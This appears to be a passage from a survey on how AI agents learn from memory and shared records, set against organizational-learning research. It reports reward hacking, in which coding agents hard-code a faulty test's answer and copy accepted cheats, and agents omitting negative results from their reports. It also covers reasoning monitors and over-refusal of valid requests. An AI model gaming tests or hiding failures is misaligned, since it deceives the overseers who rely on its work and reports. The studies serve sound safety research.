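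Das and colleagues also tested a monitor that reads an assistant's written reasoning. On Kimi K2.5, it caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught 89% of the harmful outputs for changes to memory, but only 55% for changes to tools. A faulty tool can do harm even when the assistant's reasoning looks harmless. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) calls it an open question whether an agent could stay safe through repeated updates without human input.

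### One accepted cheat

An agent may also learn from other agents' successes. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and wrote down the plan for each experiment beforehand. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

Each agent received a programming problem from ImpossibleBench in which one test expected the wrong answer. The instructions told it not to bypass the tests and to report any problem it could not complete. An honest agent therefore either failed the faulty test or reported it. A cheating agent might write code that checked for that test's input and returned the expected wrong answer.

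Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that worked for three rounds and shared a record of everyone's previous submissions. A program labeled each submission "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it failed, so it accepted cheats and rejected correct code.

In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated. A later experiment traced most of this to a sentence telling them that code passing the tests would be accepted. Of the lone agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who were not given it.

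Once an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Nobody controlled which teams produced the first cheat, so problems that were easier to cheat on may explain part of that gap. In other experiments, Vaid planted the cheats and varied their number.

| Share of agents that cheated | No accepted cheats in the record | One | Three |
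|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it saw an accepted cheat. This result may not hold for other Claude models. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found that cheating could spread from agents built on small open models to stronger commercial ones. According to Vaid, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats in that study far more often than GPT-5.5.

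### Permission or method?

An accepted cheat's label suggests to other agents that cheating is allowed, and its code shows them how to do it. Vaid's experiments suggest that both matter.

Agents copied the same cheat much more often when the record labeled it "accepted" than when it labeled it "rejected". Adding one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Some agents cited the acceptance in their written reasoning to justify copying.

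But some agents cheated even after seeing that an earlier cheat had been rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Each cheat was shown to the next agent, nearly always marked as rejected, and 59 of those 172 agents (34%) cheated anyway. Every honest solution failed the faulty test, so even a rejected cheat showed agents a method they could use. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would reduce cheating.

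The cheat spread through the shared record much as a false belief can spread through the organizational code in March's model. Most of the agents did not reject what they read, although they could have.

### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents to see how far cheating would spread from one agent. Each agent saw the previous submissions of six neighbors, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code.

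When the honest agents stayed silent, cheating spread from 11% of agents in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents cheated 44% of the time if a neighbor had cheated and 2% of the time otherwise. Exposure may not explain the whole difference, because neighbors worked on the same problem and some problems may have tempted everyone more. Vaid also found that seeing six honest teammates fail the test led 14% of agents to cheat, even with no cheat to copy.

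Warnings helped if they came early. When the honest agents in the networks warned their neighbors about the faulty test, cheating reached 12% instead of 30%. In small teams where one member had cheated, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two. But these cheats were unlabeled. In another experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabeled cheat, and 82% did after the same warning about a cheat labeled as accepted.

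Most of these results, including all the network results, come from GPT-5.6 Luna. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The results don't show how often a first cheat would appear in teams of agents doing ordinary work.

### Copying a teammate is not long-term memory

Vaid's experiments test copying between agents over a few rounds, not long-term memory. The agents read one another's recent work, and no agent built up a store of lessons over many tasks.

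Two of the experiments come closer to testing memory. In the first, agents moved on to a new problem with an empty record but stayed in the same conversation. Seventy percent of those that had seen a cheat accepted on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had not. In the second experiment, a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes. The rates were then 39% and 32%, a difference that could be due to chance. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

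Written notes therefore passed on little of the cheating in Vaid's study, although they greatly increased cheating by Claude Opus 4.8 in Liang and colleagues' study. The notes in Liang and colleagues' study came from ten sessions in which changing the test had been the right repair, so they described a procedure that the agent had good reason to trust. Vaid's first agents wrote their notes after working on only one problem. Vaid does not establish what would happen if an accepted cheat entered a memory that many agents kept using.

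## Which organizational findings carry over to AI agents

A finding about organizations is a good guide to agents if its cause is also present in agents and researchers have observed the same effect in them. Three findings meet that standard. Like organizations, agents learn too much from chance outcomes, keep using outdated methods, and repeat mistakes when nobody tests the fix. The other findings are less certain to apply, and for a few, the opposite is true of agents.

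| Finding about organizations | Do agents share the cause? | Have researchers seen the effect in agents? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| People draw confident lessons from chance results | Yes, the model that writes the lesson knows how the run ended | Yes, in six of 11 models | Carries over for some models |
| People keep a familiar method after a better one exists | Partly, since agents copy old requests but gain no skill by practice | Yes, after silent tool changes | Carries over |
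| Problems return when nobody tests the fix | Yes, many systems never test a lesson | Yes, testing screens out many harmful lessons | Carries over |
| Safe outcomes make a danger seem normal | Partly, since successes accumulate but often include no warning sign | Agents refuse less after harmless successes, but one lucky success barely matters | Similar result, probably for another reason |
| Outside observers catch what participants miss | Yes, one model often does the work and judges it | In a few tests, if the checker makes different mistakes | Plausible |
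| Quick agreement destroys useful variety | Yes, although copies of one model may start with little variety | In teams working on one problem, but seldom in long-term memory | Plausible |
| Pooling cases reveals rare dangers | Yes, one agent seldom meets a rare failure | Hardly tested | Plausible |
| Organizations learn more from failure than from success | No, an agent's failure seldom brings an investigation | Two studies found the opposite on later tasks | Reverses so far |
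| Few people read the lessons database | Only if the agent has to look for lessons | Depends on the design | Reverses when software inserts the lessons |
| Fear of blame hides failures | No, but rewards in training might act similarly | Agents omit bad results, for unknown reasons | Human cause is missing |
| Staff turnover loses experience | No, the notes stay when the model changes | A new model inherits the gaps in old notes | Carries over in a milder form |
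| Knowledge fades with time | No, stored text does not fade | Notes go out of date suddenly | Does not carry over |

Other research supports the conclusion about chance results. Nakayashiki cites a 2024 experiment in which knowing the outcome swayed language models' judgments of legal responsibility much more than it swayed people's.

Outdated methods can also survive in an agent's written notes. Xu and colleagues had agents write a memory file after one task and read it in a new session. Between 60% and 73% of these files recorded the field or value that the tool later stopped using. The share was 92% for notes that accompanied a saved reusable script.

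### Better records and faster copying

Agents differ from organizations in ways that can help or hurt. For example, they have complete logs, so nobody needs to reconstruct events from memory. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the original records help. The agent organizes its notes on long conversations as it likes, but each statement links to a source record that the agent can't change. On 1,540 questions, it answered 89.0% correctly with both notes and records, 86.0% with only the records and 80.3% with only the notes. But a complete log also preserves what the agent did while following a bad rule, and may contain private information that a company would rather not keep.

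Agents can also easily test a lesson by repeating a task with and without it, which an army can't do with a battle. But the test environment has to be realistic. If a simulated customer always rewards unreasonable refunds, repeating the test will keep confirming the wrong lesson.

A company can copy a corrected lesson to thousands of agents at once, whereas a Xerox technician had to read each new tip. The company can spread a mistake just as quickly, and instant copying removes the delay that slow learners provide in March's model. Mistakes are also hard to undo, because other notes may already build on them. Ding and colleagues call rollback (restoring an earlier state) "the rarest capability" in their survey.

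### One model that acts, writes and judges

Many agents grade their own work. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that store each past answer with a score. When there is no answer key, the same model or a similar one assigns the score. Wrong answers often get high scores, and the agent then relies on those answers most.

Suppose a system picks memories with probability proportional to

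e^(Q/T),

where Q is the stored score and T controls how strongly the system favors high scores. A wrong answer should have a score of 0. If the judge gives it 0.8 and T is 0.5, its weight rises by a factor of e^1.6, or about five. Even if the system ignores scores when it searches, the agent may see the score and rely more heavily on the answer.

On BIRD, a test of writing database queries, an agent got 52.4% right without memory, 54.0% with self-graded memory and 56.9% after the researchers corrected inflated scores. Self-grading reduced the benefit of memory but did not eliminate it. In the researchers' factual tests, using a stronger judge or one from another model family did not solve the problem, because its mistakes still overlapped with the original ones.

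Zhu and colleagues got better results with two reviewers, whose mistakes looked nearly independent. The reviewers could read the run records, including any error messages, which may have helped. A judge checking a fact from memory has no such evidence and may share the agent's false belief.

Running the code or looking up the stored order gives evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, as the lasers did at the US Army's training center. A second model is worth adding if it is given different evidence or makes different mistakes than the first, and developers can measure both.

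### Lessons that agents ignore

ReasoningBank avoids the problem of unread databases by putting lessons into the agent's instructions. Agents may also read lessons when doing so is optional. *Learning by Doing* (2026) describes a system that turns checked runs into skills, which are reusable written instructions. Its agents opened a skill in at least 93% of runs on each test.

But agents leave useful lessons unread when they have to choose among many. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 84 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark that includes hand-written skills.

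| What Claude Opus 4.6 had | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| No skills | 35.4% |
| Hand-written skills, with orders to load them all | 55.4% |
| The same skills, free to choose | 51.2% |
| The same skills mixed with irrelevant ones | 43.5% |
| A search through about 34,000 skills, including the hand-written ones | 40.1% |
| The same search without the hand-written skills | 38.4% |

When Claude could choose, it loaded all the hand-written skills in 49% of runs, and in only 31% when irrelevant ones were mixed in. So a large store brings back the old database problem of relevant entries going unused. Opening a skill also didn't always help. Kimi K2.5 opened skills more often than Claude, but its results didn't improve when it was told to load them all.

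Agents may even ignore the content of lessons that software gives them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, replaced ReasoningBank's lessons with scrambled advice, irrelevant advice or meaningless symbols. Success on four groups of web tasks barely changed, although it fell when the researchers removed the lessons section. In other memory systems, agents depended heavily on raw records of past runs but little on the lessons drawn from them.

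This is hard to reconcile with the many experiments in which a bad lesson changed what an agent did. Those lessons may have recommended a specific action that fitted the next task. Zhao and colleagues found that many ordinary lessons were too vague to guide behavior, so scrambling them would change little. An average success rate can also hide a few tasks where one bad instruction does a lot of harm.

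The low use of lessons databases in organizations only partly carries over to AI agents. Inserting lessons automatically ensures that they reach an agent, but the agent may still ignore a vague lesson or follow a specific one where it doesn't apply.

### Does a shared store make agents think alike?

Agents can lose variety quickly. *The Interaction Tax* (2026) reports that when agents read each other's complete solutions, their solutions converged within one round. More capable agents may not avoid this. In *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search* (2026), agents with stronger reasoning concentrated on the most informative paths, so they explored fewer alternatives and gained less from communicating.

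*CoMem* (2026) comes closer to long-term memory. On one set of planning problems, a team of agents solved 67.8% without memory but only 59.5% with an existing shared memory system. The paper attributes the drop to unverified records and to the agents' roles gradually blurring, but these results don't separate the two causes. The paper also promotes its own memory system, which raised the score of another team of agents from 70.0% to 72.7% on the same problems.

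Sharing has benefits too. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026) finds that a team of communicating agents can beat the best result from the same number working alone. It suggests that earlier teams did badly because they couldn't tell better solutions from worse ones, and gave up good answers for bad ones. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) notes that communication spreads improvements over a long run when solutions can be checked reliably, but makes proposals more alike as soon as agents read one another's full solutions.

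This fits March's model, in which the organization improves only because it can identify its better-informed members. Variety is also less valuable when most of the alternatives are wrong. *A computational study explaining processes underlying phase transition* (2018) reran March's model with more false beliefs at the start and found that fast learning gave better results than slow learning.

*The Interaction Tax* suggests that a developer might keep some variety by sharing scores, short descriptions of methods, and causes of failure instead of whole solutions. Nobody has shown that this works in a memory that many agents use for months.

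### Pooling failures that one agent rarely sees

If a failure happens once in 10,000 tasks, a company whose agent does 500 such tasks a month will see it about once every 20 months. If 200 such companies pooled their records, they would see about ten cases a month, enough to look for a common cause.

Agent logs would also provide a count of all the cases, which the anesthesia claims project lacked. Developers could then calculate the risk per task and compare the failures with similar tasks that went well.

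The case for pooling may be even stronger for agents than for doctors, because many companies use the same few models. A weakness in one model can affect all its customers, and a single fix could help them all. But companies would have to agree on what counts as the same failure and remove private information. The evidence from anesthesia is also stronger for pooling as a way to find patterns than for any particular remedy.

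### Failures that go unreported

An agent has no career to protect, but it may still leave failures out of its reports. In *Absorbing State Phase Transitions*, agents that chose what to share often omitted experimental results, especially negative ones that could have ruled out wrong ideas. To eliminate those ideas, their teams needed more connections between agents than teams that shared results automatically. The difference was larger when agents reported less.

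Reward pressure could produce such omissions if training favors answers that look successful. The study did not test this, and the agents may have omitted negative results as unimportant. Vaid found that a promise of acceptance led more lone agents to cheat, but this is only indirect evidence because those agents were not deciding whether to disclose a failure.

If a surgeon doesn't report a complication, colleagues may never learn of it. A developer can catch an agent's unreported failures in a way that hospitals usually can't, because the agent's software can record every result automatically and a program can compare that log with the agent's report. This works even if the agent is dishonest, although somebody still has to look at the discrepancies.

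### When a new model inherits old notes

Replacing a model is a little like replacing an employee who leaves detailed notes. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) tested this kind of handover with two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model wrote notes on 48 invented histories, and both models then answered 160 questions about each history. The answers were random codes, so neither model could have learned them in training.

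| What the model could read | Llama's accuracy | Qwen's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Notes written by Llama | 37.6% | 33.9% |
| Notes written by Qwen | 47.5% | 47.2% |
| Fixed-format records written by Llama | 84.6% | 98.8% |
| Fixed-format records written by Qwen | 84.5% | 98.8% |
| The full history | 71.2% | 91% |

Qwen's score fell 13 percentage points when it used Llama's notes, while Llama's rose 10 points when it used Qwen's. Performance depended more on which model wrote the notes than on whether a model was reading its own. In an earlier check, Qwen's notes had kept 86% of the necessary evidence and Llama's only 65%. The main risk in a handover may therefore be poor notes rather than a new reader who misunderstands good ones.

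The fixed-format records stored facts under set headings, such as a project and its deadline, and worked equally well whichever model had filled them in. But the headings were designed for these histories, and a working agent may need to record something that fits none of them.

Repairing the notes without the original history never brought them back to 90% of the accuracy of fresh notes. With the history, Qwen reached that level in 34 of 48 cases, at a typical cost of about 76 cents. Llama never reached it because it ran out of output space before finishing.

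The search system can also lose information during an upgrade. When Goyal and Ray replaced the embedding model for the whole store, accuracy rose from 42.6% to 54.5%. When they converted half of it, accuracy reached only 47.5%, and nothing warned the user that the search had become unreliable.

Memories seem to transfer more easily between newer models. In Fu and colleagues' tests, every pairing of three writer models and four reader models answered between 90% and 93% of questions correctly. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports that skills developed with a mid-sized model raised Claude Opus 5's score on retail tasks by 15.6 points but gave three other models no measurable gain. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) finds that agents benefit from another model's memories, but most from their own.

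If a company keeps the original records and tests the new model on the old notes, it can avoid much of the loss that David and Brachet found when paramedics left. It should also check whether the new model still needs the notes, since a warning about the old model's tendencies may only hinder the new one.

### Frontier Autolab

The content of an agent's memory might also shape its decisions over a much longer period. Ghosh (2026), in *Frontier Autolab*, had language models run a simulated technology company that was supposed to reinvent itself in nine periods from 1990 to 2040. Each period followed the same steps:

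1. Three departments read a briefing on the state of technology and propose strategies.
2. A red team, whose job is to find faults, attacks the proposals.
3. The board decides what the company will become.
4. A judge scores the decision and adds lessons to a playbook. For the first six periods, the judge first describes what really happened.

Later proposals must cite the playbook or argue against it. In three of Ghosh's four simulation runs, the lessons were mainly about technology, markets and buyers, such as "bridges expire when the standards war ends." The companies in those runs changed their identity at all eight transitions between periods.

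In the remaining run, the lessons covered only how to test an idea, such as finding a paying customer and deciding beforehand when to stop. The company in that run changed its identity at only three of the eight transitions. It ran small manual trials for 50 simulated years and never built a product, yet it received the highest average score for the historical periods.

Ghosh concludes that the content of each company's memory determined its character. That is plausible, but the cautious company also had an unusual red team, which kept its own memory and set numerical conditions for continuing. In one case, the company had to stop unless three of ten managers confirmed a problem. The red team could have caused both the company's cautious lessons and its cautious decisions.

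The runs were not independent either. The later runs probably had access to records from the first, and one of them reused the first run's company names for the first four periods. One run used Claude Opus 5.5 and three used OpenAI's Luna 6. In each run, the same model played both the company and the judge, and it already knew much of the history. A better test would give identical companies different playbooks and repeat each condition many times. Ghosh has proposed five to ten runs per condition, including some with no playbook or no red team.

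In all 24 historical decisions, the judge also rated the companies' grasp of the coming change above their choice of what to build, by an average of 1.9 points on a ten-point scale. In 1990, for example, one department identified hypertext as important, but the board chose an email gateway that fitted the company's existing assets. This looks like a competency trap, although the judge's hindsight may have made the missed opportunity seem more obvious than it was.

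### Giving people control of the memory

*Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (Kirchdorfer, Rebmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared memory in which experts approve every change. The researchers work at SAP Signavio, a business software company. Their system breaks policies and other records into individual rules. Each rule has a name, its source, the situations where it applies, the required action and the reason for it.

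One rule might require every purchase request to name a cost center, so the company knows which department is responsible for the expense. Software checks whether a new rule duplicates or contradicts an old one. An expert, perhaps from the finance department, then accepts, edits or rejects it. Recording each rule's source and reason addresses Levitt and March's concern that routines pass on lessons without their history.

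The researchers tested an early version with nine invented company documents and ten purchase requests, each repeated four times. The agent had to create the correct request, or refuse if the request broke a rule.

| What the agent could use | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No company information | 30% | 30% |
| Search through the documents | 70% | 80% |
| Memory made of separate rules | 88% | 95% |

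When an employee asked for notebooks without naming a cost center, ordinary search missed the rule requiring one because it was in a finance policy that did not mention notebooks. The new memory supplied that rule because its scope was every purchase. Most of the new memory's remaining errors were refusals of valid requests, which the researchers traced to a rule with too broad a scope.

This test is stronger evidence for the format than for the human approval, because software extracted the rules. The test also used a small sample of ten requests about one process.

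Some evidence favors human-written lessons. *SoK* (2026) cites SkillsBench results in which hand-written skills raised success by an average of 16.2 percentage points, while skills that models wrote for themselves lowered it by 1.3 points. But Liu and colleagues point out that some of the hand-written skills almost spell out the solution to the test task. An expert writing general advice for unknown future tasks would probably help less.

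Human review also takes time. An agent that does 200 tasks a day and writes up to three lessons after each could propose 600 changes a day. A hurried reviewer may approve them as mechanically as some NASA managers checked the lessons database. It would make more sense to reserve human approval for lessons that affect money, safety or permissions, and to test the rest automatically.

### One lesson through six stages

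Suppose a clinic's agent orders a box of gloves from its usual supplier, and the website times out. The agent then orders from a backup supplier and reports success. But the first order had gone through, so the clinic will receive two boxes. A careless agent might record the lesson that it should use the backup supplier next time.

The clinic could use a safeguard at each stage. Researchers have tested most of these separately, usually in simulations, but not all six together.

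1. **Record.** Software saves every request and reply, then looks up the open orders with both suppliers. This reveals the duplicate. Checking the stored result was also the most reliable remedy for silent tool changes in Xu and colleagues' tests.

2. **Judge.** A program compares the two open orders with the request for one box and marks the run as a failure. It does not rely on the agent's opinion of its own work, which Asadolahi and colleagues found could inflate the scores of wrong answers.

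3. **Infer a lesson.** The agent has the suppliers' records in front of it. The usual supplier had filled 192 of its last 200 orders, and the backup 150 of 200. Even if the time-out counts as a failure, the usual supplier's rate falls only from 96% to 95.5%, so the agent has no reason to switch. Its instructions let it say that nothing needs to change, which was part of the revision that worked best in Nakayashiki's experiment. It writes a narrower lesson: "After a time-out, check for an open order before ordering again." Stating the condition matters, because Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Not to Imitate*, found that skills drawn only from successes made models more confident in the wrong tool when a new task merely looked similar.

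4. **Store.** The system saves the lesson with its date, the reason for it and a link to the original log. The purchasing manager approves it because it affects spending. Later updates may delete the lesson but not reword it, because Zhang and colleagues found rewriting to be the most damaging step.

5. **Retrieve.** The software shows the lesson only when an order times out, with few other lessons beside it, since extra lessons made ReasoningBank's agent less successful. Because the agent might still ignore the lesson, the ordering software also blocks a second order for the same item on the same day unless a person approves it. Like the redesigned hospital tubing, this safeguard rests more on safety engineering than on agent experiments.

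6. **Validate or retire.** Before the agent relies on the lesson, the developer tests it on simulated time-outs, on similar cases where it shouldn't apply, and on ordinary orders. In *When Should Agents Remember?*, leaving out the tests on similar cases nearly tripled the share of harmful lessons in the store. The clinic then counts duplicate orders per thousand time-outs, as the Army counted friendly-fire incidents before and after its plan. If the supplier later changes its website, the developer tests the lesson again and deletes it if it no longer helps. The developer also leaves the runs that followed it out of the next round of lesson writing, because Wang and colleagues found signs that a faulty rule can return through the records it shaped.
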